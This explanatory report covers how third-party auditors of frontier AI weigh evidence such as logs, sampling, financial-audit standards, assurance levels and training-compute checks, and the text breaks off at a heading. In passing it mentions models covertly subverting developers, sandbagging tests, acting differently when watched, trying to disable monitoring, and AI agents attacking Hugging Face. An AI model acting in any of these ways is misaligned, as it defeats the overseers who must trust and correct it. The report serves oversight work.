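# Evidence standards for third-party audits of frontier AI, and when automatic logs can replace human auditors

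## What an AI audit is and what it must establish

In an AI audit, people outside an AI company check what the company says about its systems and about how it builds and runs them. The idea comes from older fields. Accountants with no stake in a firm inspect its books and tell investors whether the published figures are right. Independent laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners so that buyers don't have to worry about fires. The vacuum cleaner example comes from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who was interviewed for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) when he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI. Brundage complained that AI companies write their own rules for such checks and that nobody requires them to bring in outsiders.

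Frontier AI companies make statements with every new model about how much computation went into training it, which dangerous tasks it failed at, and what stops people from misusing it. Customers, insurers and governments act on these statements. An audit has to establish which statements are true and how much confidence the evidence supports.

### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI systems at or near the best performance available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for how audits of these systems should work, counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition includes OpenAI's Astra model, released in 2026, but excludes self-driving car software, however good, because it can only drive.

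A *developer* is a company that trains a frontier model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, for instance by training it further or connecting it to new tools. OpenAI is a developer, but a bank that uses OpenAI's model for its customer chat is not.

A *third-party audit* is a systematic, evidence-based check of a developer's claims or practices by an independent organisation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first frontier AI audits and place it at the lowest of their four proposed grades of assurance.

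A *claim* is a specific statement that an audit can confirm or refute, such as "two people must approve every release." An auditor can't check a statement as vague as "We take safety seriously."

*Verification* checks whether a specific claim is true, while *evaluation* measures or characterises the properties of a system or an organisation. For example, an auditor verifies a training figure by recomputing it from the developer's records, and evaluates a model's hacking ability by giving it two hundred exercises and counting how many it solves. One piece of work can do both. If the developer had claimed that the model solves fewer than ten of those exercises, the count would also verify or refute that claim.

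A *representation* is a formal statement by company staff that an auditor takes on trust unless something else confirms it. For example, the head of research might sign a letter stating that the company has trained no larger model. Representations already affect what auditors can publish. In November 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, agreed to assess OpenAI's models. Under the terms quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. A published finding may therefore rest only on OpenAI's word.

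A *log* is a record that a machine writes automatically as events happen. When data-centre management software assigns a thousand chips to a training job, it writes a line with the time, the job and the chips. Meeting minutes are a document, not a log, because a person chose what went into them. A *transcript* is the log of one AI run: its inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A coding assistant's transcript would contain the user's request, each command the assistant ran, the error messages that came back and the final answer.

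### Who audits in late 2026, and on what terms

Audits of frontier AI are mostly voluntary, and a few small organisations do them under private contracts. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page text did not explain how the reviews should proceed, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* pointed out. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

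The legal position is less clear. NPR reported after the signing that no law required third-party evaluations, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them. That may be slightly too categorical. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the campaign group Transparency Coalition credits three US states with preparing the ground for outside audits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also see momentum towards mandatory audits and related assessments in recent laws in New York City, California and the EU. Still, preparing the ground for audits falls short of imposing a general duty to admit auditors.

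In practice, access depends on what each company will sign. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 cover Apollo, METR and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what these assessors may see where their work needs it: saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Other evaluators get far less time. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed on five business days to test Astra before its release and received four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 business days or more are often necessary. A contract seen by Reuters can also bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

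### Five types of claim

Most of the claims that auditors meet fall into five types, and the type largely decides what evidence could settle the matter.

| Type | A sentence a company might write |
|---|---|
| Quantity | "We used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train this model." |
| Identity | "The model that the auditors tested in May is the one our customers use today." |
| Event | "Our safety team completed the release check before launch." |
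| Disposition | "The model cannot design a biological weapon and will not try to disable its own monitoring." |
| Judgement | "Our safeguards against misuse are adequate for a public release." |

A quantity claim gives a number, such as the FLOP used in a training run. FLOP (floating-point operations) are the individual arithmetic steps that make up training, and a company's machines can count them or at least supply the figures for an estimate. "None of our runs used more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP" is much harder to audit than "This run used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP", because it covers every run the company has ever made and the auditor must also know that no run is missing from the list. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the central difficulty of the most demanding audits.

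An identity claim is a claim that what an auditor examined matches what people use. A commercial AI product consists of a model together with hidden instructions, filters, tools and software that routes each request, and companies frequently adjust these parts. A relaxed filter or a new tool can change what users can get out of the product even if the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call such changes configuration drift. A useful identity claim therefore has to specify whether only the weights must match or the whole system.

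Event claims are about something that happened at a particular time, such as staff running a test, an executive approving a launch, or a monitor raising an alarm. These claims are comparatively easy to check because events tend to leave traces. One sample finding in *Frontier AI Auditing* is that a company followed its "release gate", the internal check a model must pass before launch. An auditor could confirm this without learning whether the check was any good.

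Claims about a model's dispositions concern what it would do, mostly in situations that have not arisen. A tester may conclude that a model cannot write a working attack program when a more skilled tester could have got it to do so. A claim that a model will not do something may also be wrong, because a model that behaves well under test may behave differently elsewhere. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only who appeared to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the requester appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but still undesirable in an audit. Careful auditors word such findings narrowly. Another of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions, for example, covers only what the auditor found in three weeks of working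 through the model's programming interface.

A judgement compares facts with a standard. Whether safeguards are "adequate" depends on which attackers the company has in mind and how much harm it is prepared to risk, so two auditors with the same evidence may disagree. Such disagreements are harder to resolve because, as Krywko notes, nobody has yet settled what a rigorous audit of a frontier model consists of.

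Real claims often mix the types. Apollo's work at OpenAI concerns subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and the terms that thezvi quotes divide the question into four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is a claim that an event did not happen, so it requires complete records and someone who can recognise an attempt. Two others, that strong tests do not elicit subversion and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable, are claims about dispositions. The remaining claim, that training did not incentivise subversion, depends on both the events of training, meaning which behaviour was rewarded, and a judgement about how they affected the model.

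### Why public information does not settle them

The main public source on a new model is its system card, a report in which the developer describes the model's properties and risks. According to NPR, system cards often give test results with little explanation of how the developer reached them. Brundage and colleagues write that readers of public material usually can't tell exactly how a test was run, whether its result holds under other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news.

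How much outsiders can check depends on the type of claim. They can estimate the compute behind a model, but they do not see the chips running. The model name in a menu does not show which version is currently running or which filters are applied. Release checks happen in internal systems. Dispositions are the most open to public scrutiny, since anyone with an account can question the model, and such testing has found real faults. But the public product has its safeguards switched on, so testing it gives little idea of what the model could do if they failed. Developers also run models that only their own staff or selected customers can use, and some of these have weaker safeguards than the public product. Judging whether safeguards are adequate requires knowing what they are.

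More openness would narrow the gap, and Brundage and colleagues think companies could publish more than they do. But openness would not close the gap, because companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A full description of a filter would help people evade it, training methods are valuable trade secrets, and stored conversations contain users' private information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the remedy that financial auditing adopted long ago, in which an independent expert examines the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

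### The case for logs, and the worry about them

Much of the confidential material consists of logs, and some people hope these could replace part of the auditors' work, partly because auditors are scarce. The job needs technical skill and an understanding of how organisations govern themselves, and Kahn observes that the few people with both often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. The field is very short of the people needed to staff teams this way.

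Speed is another reason, because developers change their products from week to week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A team that visits twice a year cannot keep up. A program that reads configuration logs could compare the live system with the audited one every hour, while human auditors examine things that change more slowly, such as how a company makes its decisions.

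Auditors may also have too much material to read themselves. AI models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word, and a single long run can use millions of them. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read once at 250 words a minute. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, but its judgement may be worse than a person's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents delegated much of their analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

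Logs of ordinary use are also useful because they capture a model's behaviour when nobody is testing it. Chiodo argues that auditors need to sample that behaviour when the model does not think it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced. He told Krywko that having people review randomly chosen interactions does not let them anticipate new problems. This seems right, but an auditor who only wants to know whether something has already happened may not need to anticipate anything.

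However, the company under audit makes and holds the logs. Its engineers decide which events the software records, how long the records are kept and which of them the auditor receives. The auditor can therefore receive incomplete logs even if nobody is dishonest. Reuters reported that the Hugging Face investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had flagged gaps in the data. They noticed the gaps because they were reading closely and could ask questions. A program that checked only the files it was given might have missed them.

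Deliberate falsification is harder still to catch. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who, when asked for a model's response to one input, sometimes hands over its response to another. Their simulated auditor had to spot the swaps across 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Access to the models' internal workings helped the auditor more than extra queries or computing power did. Small classifiers differ greatly from frontier systems, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that an auditor who sees only what the developer reports can miss a substitution that inspecting the model would expose.

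Chiodo's objection would apply even to perfect records. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because auditors mainly need access to people. He overstates this, since auditors can answer some questions from files alone. But the log of a release check may contain only a time and the word "passed", so the auditor has to ask someone what the check tested and who set the pass mark.

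## What makes audit evidence reliable

Financial auditors, like AI auditors, mostly examine records that come from the company they are checking. Over decades they have written rules for when to rely on such records. In the United States the rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing, in which ISA 500 covers evidence. The two sets of standards share their main ideas.

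### Sufficient, relevant and reliable

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors to have enough evidence ("sufficient") of good enough quality ("appropriate"). Appropriate evidence is both relevant to the claim being audited and reliable, meaning that the auditor can trust it.

Auditors need more evidence when a false statement is more likely, and less when each piece is better. But they can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same. If the head of safety emails an auditor to say that a release check took place, the auditor would learn almost nothing from nine more of her emails but a lot from a record on the server that ran the check.

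Relevance depends partly on the direction of the test. An auditor checking whether a company has overstated its stock picks items from the books and looks for them in the warehouse. To check whether the books omit stock, the auditor has to start in the warehouse. Similarly, finding a training run that is missing from a company's list requires a starting point outside the list, such as records of what all the company's chips were doing.

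The PCAOB roughly ranks sources of audit evidence by reliability. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the standard.

| More reliable | Less reliable | Example from an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source outside the company | Internal sources only | A cloud provider's bill for rented chips, against the developer's own spreadsheet |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence that reaches the auditor indirectly | Rerunning a safety test, against reading the developer's report of it |
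| An original document | A copy or a converted file | The log on the server, against an extract that an engineer exported |
| Records under effective internal controls | Records under weak controls | A log that engineers cannot edit, against one that any of them can |

The distinction between originals and copies needs some adjustment for AI, because a digital copy can be identical to its original. A file's reliability depends on whether anyone could have changed it on the way to the auditor. The PCAOB similarly ties the reliability of digitised documents to the company's controls over converting and keeping them.

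The ranking also has exceptions, and its criteria can favor different sources. An outside tester with four days of access to a model is more independent than the developer's own team but may know much less about the model. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to investigate further to resolve the conflict and consider whether it casts doubt on other parts of the audit.

Under PCAOB standards, staff interviews alone cannot support a conclusion that an internal control works. A finding by Apollo that rested only on OpenAI's formal attestation would not meet this standard. The rule also qualifies Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can explain what a bare "passed" in a log refers to, but the auditor should confirm the explanation, for instance by rerunning the check.

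### Records that the company made

An auditor who uses records the company produced must test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep them that way. The auditor must also judge whether the records are detailed enough for the purpose.

Suppose a developer supplies a log of every change to the filters on its chatbot. The auditor could compare some entries with the filters that were running at the time, and check that some known changes appear in the log. Alternatively, the auditor could check which changes the logging software records, who can switch it off, and who can edit the file afterwards. For a log with millions of lines, the second approach usually takes less work, because evidence that the logging is reliable supports every entry. But the auditor then needs evidence that the logging was reliable for the whole period, including any time when the software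 was being repaired.

A newer rule covers electronic records that a company receives from a third party and forwards to its auditor. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025). The auditor must find out where the record came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified the record, or test the controls that would prevent this. A cloud provider's usage statement is therefore weaker evidence when the developer forwards it than when the provider sends it directly to the auditor.

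Auditors who follow these rules can still miss serious deception. The PCAOB does not expect financial auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They must investigate signs that a document is false, but a good forgery may show none. An AI audit that aims to rule out deliberate fraud therefore needs stronger methods than financial auditing normally uses.

### How much evidence is enough

Auditors cannot reach certainty, so they decide how large a risk of error they will accept. The usual textbook model calls this *audit risk*: the chance that an auditor approves a statement that is wrong by enough to matter. The model splits it into three factors:

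Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the statement would be wrong if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks would fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it.

Take the claim that every model released last year had passed its safety check. Staff work under tight deadlines, so the auditor puts the inherent risk that somebody skipped a check at 80%. The company has software that blocks unchecked releases, but it is new, and the auditor puts the chance of its failing at 50%. The auditor will accept an overall risk of 5%. Then:

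0.05 = 0.80 × 0.50 × detection risk

Detection risk = 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125

The auditor's own tests may miss a skipped check at most 12.5% of the time, a limit called the permitted detection risk. If any engineer can bypass the software without leaving a trace, the auditor should not rely on it and should set control risk at 100%. The permitted detection risk then falls to 6.25%, so the auditor has to do more testing. If the software fails only 10% of the time, the permitted detection risk rises to 62.5%. Good internal controls, including good logs, can therefore greatly reduce audit work.

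These numbers look somewhat more precise than they are. Nobody has statistics on how often frontier AI developers misstate their release checks, so an auditor would be guessing at the 80%. More importantly, the permitted detection risk means little if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Managers who bypass the release software may also edit the log and coach the staff the auditor interviews. The company's controls and the auditor's tests then fail for the same reason, and an auditor who based the detection risk on experience with honest errors will have greatly underestimated it.

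Random sampling lets an auditor calculate the chance of drawing a false log entry. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a log are false. A randomly chosen entry is then genuine with probability 0.99, and the chance that *n* random entries are all genuine is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so 299 random entries give the auditor a 95% chance of drawing at least one false entry. The required sample is nearly the same for a log of a hundred thousand lines as for one of a hundred million.

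The rarer false entries are, the more entries an auditor must check to find one. If one entry in a thousand is false, the auditor needs to check 2,995, but at one in a million the number rises to about three million, which no human team will read. This seriously limits AI audits, because a model's attempt to disable its monitoring could be important even if it happened only once in a million runs.

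Software can avoid the need to sample by reading every entry. The PCAOB allows auditors to examine a whole population of records, and says this might make sense when they can automate the procedure effectively. Logs are well suited to this, provided that the software can recognise the relevant entries. Missed entries also increase the sample size needed. If a reviewer spots only half of the false entries in a sample, the required sample in the original example rises from 299 to 598.

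The sample must also be random. Auditors often pick entries that look suspicious or involve large amounts, which is a sensible way to find problems, but the PCAOB does not let them project the results onto the entries they didn't pick. The calculation is also invalid if the company chooses the sample. And no sample, whatever its size, can include an entry that someone deleted before the auditor received the file.

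### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of confidence in their conclusions. For *limited assurance*, they do less work and report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement they checked is wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, they do enough work to say that the statement is right in all important respects. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but it still leaves room for error.

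The distinction already applies outside accounting. The international standard ISAE 3000 covers assurance on subjects other than historical financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that the standard fits AI systems too. BABL AI is an audit firm and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the standard's basic structure seems to apply. It distinguishes between the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who gives the conclusion. The responsible party may also do the measuring, as when a developer tests its own model and an auditor reviews the tests.

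Sometimes an auditor cannot reach either degree of assurance because the company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues propose that if the company refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against it, which is called an *adverse inference*. They also want a fair process for settling disputes over access, since some refusals are legitimate.

Drawing an adverse inference means treating a company's refusal to provide evidence as a sign that it has something to hide. This has been presented as consistent with financial auditing practice, but it appears to go a step further. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence usually qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. Readers learn that the auditor could not check the accounts, and they draw their own conclusions. With an adverse inference, the auditor would draw the conclusion for them.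 This would be useful in AI audits because, if a refusal led only to a gap in the report, a company with something to hide would do best to refuse. But a company may refuse to show its weights because it fears theft, and an auditor who treated every such refusal as a sign of guilt would often be wrong.

### How a sound audit can mislead

Evidence can meet all these tests and still mislead readers if it covers the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for the mistake of judging a whole company from only a part of it or a simplified picture of it. They describe four ways this happens.

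*Portfolio blindness* occurs when auditors examine the best-known system and overlook riskier ones. A developer typically has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit may correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss a poorly controlled internal coding agent with access to the company's servers.

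Configuration drift, which makes an audit out of date as the product changes, is another abstraction error. Even on the first day, the results may not apply to what customers use if the auditor tested a trial version and never confirmed that customers get the same settings.

A third error is to assume that safe components make a safe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but carry out the same task in small steps when software lets it call tools and work for hours. A model with worrying abilities may also pose little risk inside a system with strong controls. Testing the model alone can therefore understate or overstate the system's risk.

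The last, *boundary mismatch*, concerns security. A company may protect its public product well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the storage for its model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they suspect there are more cases the public doesn't know about.

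Better logs of the audited system would not prevent most of these errors. A complete and genuine log of the public chatbot, for example, contains nothing about an internal coding agent. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how its people make decisions. All of this would be hard to cover in a three-week audit, so they also propose a scale that shows readers how thorough a given audit was.

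### The four AI Assurance Levels

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and check more for themselves. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are rough and very uncertain. The readiness column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness | Logs and similar records |
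|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible, with early pilots | No company logs listed |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Samples of training and testing logs; records of how the company allocated its chips |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years for the lead auditor | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon | Detailed logs with cryptographic provenance |
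| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | Tamper-evident logging across the infrastructure |

#### AAL-1

At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system, mostly through *black-box access* (sending inputs and seeing outputs). The auditor still has more access than an ordinary customer, and can try several versions of the model, see its written reasoning and the scores it gives to possible next words, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies an organisation chart, a list of key staff, an overview of its safeguards and written representations, including some about how it trained the model.

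The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Testers also do some *red-teaming*, in which they try to break the safeguards. The auditor reads the documents and interviews key staff about who reports to whom.

A typical conclusion is that in three weeks of testing the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Limited assurance uses the same negative wording. An audit at this level can find abilities that show up in standard tests, obvious gaps between policies and documents, and basic safeguard failures. It cannot find abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, secret systems or training runs, or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit.

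#### AAL-2

At AAL-2 the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. The auditor has *grey-box* access to important systems, which means seeing some of the model's internals. The company provides parts of the training data, information on past incidents, records of major decisions, and its *safety cases* (structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough). The auditor can remove every safeguard to examine it, and can interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams.

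With this access, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to check that staff ran them as described. The auditor also looks for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Statistical signatures of the model's behaviour help show whether customers get the model the auditor examined. Staff interviews and release checklists show whether the company follows its written procedures when a deadline is close.

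The sample conclusion is positive this time. The auditor reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that the company followed its release gate. Such an audit can reveal negligence, cherry-picked test results, basic security failures, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas it examined. It is likely to miss long-running concealment, secret training runs, and problems in areas it did not sample. The auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If the company chose the log samples, the auditor is also trusting it to have chosen representative ones.

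OpenAI's November 2026 agreements look closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in length and access, since Apollo is staying for four months and assessors may see source code and training data. Whether the finished work qualifies as AAL-2 will depend on how much the assessors confirm for themselves.

#### AAL-3

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default. The auditor has *white-box access* (full access to the models, including their weights) and may examine any system or decision, interview all relevant staff, and read internal messages about safety and security as people write them. Automated monitoring checks for changes in model behaviour and for undeclared training. Human auditors review large training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules while the company is still deciding on them. The certification lapses or drops to a lower grade when something important changes.

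Auditors rely on logs much more at this level than at AAL-2. The logs must be detailed and have *cryptographic provenance*, a mathematical link between a record and the process that produced it. Combined with an account of how the company used its chips, they should let the auditor rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment and corner-cutting. It could still fail if someone has compromised the monitoring system or the hardware, or if several parties collude. The auditor has to assume that the monitoring works and at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

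#### AAL-4

AAL-4 is meant for that sceptical party. It could be used for an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety standards, in which each side would expect the other to cheat if it could. Auditors should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems with their safeguards removed. They might conclude, for example, that the company kept to restrictions on further training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. The remaining gaps would be evasion methods that nobody had thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

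Much of the evidence comes from machines. Logs across the infrastructure are tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave a detectable trace. Chips produce *hardware attestations*, signed statements about the code they are running. The auditors also destroy some chips to check them for tampering.

AAL-4 involves more people than any other level. Several independently chosen teams, with no shared dependencies, check the same company. They inspect its buildings with little or no notice and interview staff. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting theft or unaccounted-for computing power. These measures can reveal activity outside the logging system, which even perfect logs would miss. For example, the official log would not record chips running in an undeclared building, but an electrician who works there may know about them.

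Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and those are the levels at which logs might matter most as evidence.

### What the field asks of assessors

The assurance levels describe how thorough an audit is, and other documents set out what to expect of auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. They say it requires that evaluators' payment not depend on the results and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Evaluators must also be free to choose what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour in question, and what counts as success or failure. A published assessment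 should state its scope, who carried it out, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

These requirements help readers judge how far they can trust a result. For instance, if an evaluator reports having only black-box access, readers know that the findings contain no direct evidence about the model's internals. But the standard, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, mainly covers the evaluator's independence and the terms of the work, and does not appear to specify how much evidence is enough to call a safeguard adequate.

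*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the developers' view. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that assessors would examine. The Forum asks assessors for rigorous, clearly documented methods, expertise in the relevant risk, and proof, before they receive sensitive information, that they can protect it. It asks developers to give assessors appropriate access, which it describes as the minimum information necessary.

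This last condition is a reasonable protection against leaks, but it conflicts with the need for completeness. An auditor often cannot know which records are necessary before seeing what exists. If the company alone chooses the records, it also decides which problems the auditor can find.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three roles for outsiders. In *confirmation*, they check the developer's own tests and reasoning. In *robustness* work, they examine the same safety claims with their own methods. In *supplementation*, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks. Only the first two test the developer's claims. Supplementation may improve safety, but an organisation that designed a developer's tests would be a poor choice to audit them later. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between audits and consulting for similar reasons.

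Confirmation can take several forms, and the Forum acknowledges weaknesses in each. Assessors who repeat a test often discover errors in the original code or find that a slightly different prompt changes the result. But they need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model, which they often cannot get, and even then the model may answer differently each time. Assessors who only review a test's design cannot catch errors that appear when it runs. Reviewers of safety arguments can spot faulty logic, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but the documents they read describe the system as its designers intended it, which may differ from the system in operation.

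To save time, the Forum suggests repeating mainly tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This is a good use of scarce assessors. But under the PCAOB's rule on hand-picked items, successfully repeating those tests would not justify claiming that the others were sound.

### The missing criteria

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no equivalent rules. The Forum wrote in August 2025 that its report described current practice because prescribed standards did not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in January 2026 that no set of audit criteria for frontier AI was universally accepted or sufficiently detailed.

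Several standards projects advanced later in 2026, but none seems to have filled this gap. In April an IEEE working group approved the first draft of P8000.1, which will provide a method and criteria for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems. The draft covers AI in general and is some way from becoming an accepted standard. In August the US standards agency NIST was still asking for comments on a new framework for AI evaluation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That framework is also broad and is meant to cover everything from simple statistical models to AI agents.

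The most specific guidance for outside evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guide covers tests that software scores, mostly tests of what a model can do. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, confirm that the test measures it, and record each change they make to the procedure and what effect the change had.

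The network warns in its guide that evaluators who automate scoring may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. It therefore wants them to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The warning applies equally to automatic reading of logs. An auditor who uses an AI model to search millions of transcripts for signs of sabotage could have people read a random few hundred and count how often the model got them wrong.

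But the guide doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. An evaluator who follows it may get a sound score and still have no agreed rule for deciding whether that score supports the developer's claim that the model is safe to release. For now, the auditor and the company have to settle such rules case by case, so two companies that both pass an audit may have met quite different standards.

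## Measuring training compute from records

Training compute is a partial exception to this shortage of agreed criteria. The EU and California have written compute thresholds into law, and the EU has published instructions for estimating the figure. An auditor can therefore recalculate a developer's number and compare it with a legal threshold. Ruling out undeclared training runs, which is the completeness problem here, takes far more evidence.

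### Two calculations for one run

Suppose that a developer trained a language model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is close to the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers call the share of the top speed that chips actually reach their *utilisation*, and here it is 40%. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

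20,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The auditor can also calculate the total from the model, without knowing anything about the chips. The model has 4 × 10¹¹ *parameters* (another word for its weights) and processed 2.6 × 10¹³ tokens in training. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: two when the model predicts the next token, and four when the training software works out how to improve the prediction. This gives:

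6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Auditors can check the calculations against each other because they draw on different records. The number of chips and the dates appear in data-centre logs or a cloud provider's bills, while the model's size and the token count come from the model file and the training software. Suppose the developer deleted half of the chips from its logs. The remaining 10,000 would have needed a utilisation of 80% to train this model in 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) reports that developers commonly reach about 50% in training, so 80% would be a reason to look for chips missing from the logs. A utilisation of 8% would also be suspicious, because the chips would have had plenty of time for other work.

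The auditor should also ask where the utilisation figure came from. Engineers often calculate it by dividing the operations the model needed by the operations the chips could have done at top speed. If the developer's 40% came from that division, the two totals will match no matter how many chips the developer declares. The auditor could get an independent figure from counters built into the chips, or from a short test on the same machines.

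Other inputs are easy to get wrong. The factor of six suits *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. A *mixture of experts* sends each token through only part of the network, so the auditor should count only the parameters each token uses. A chip's top speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. For example, an H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

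Published estimates can be hard to reproduce for this reason. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) estimates that 10²⁶ FLOP would require around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time at that utilisation. The estimate seems to assume a lower peak speed or include a generous margin, but a reader can't tell which from the chip count alone.

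### What the law counts

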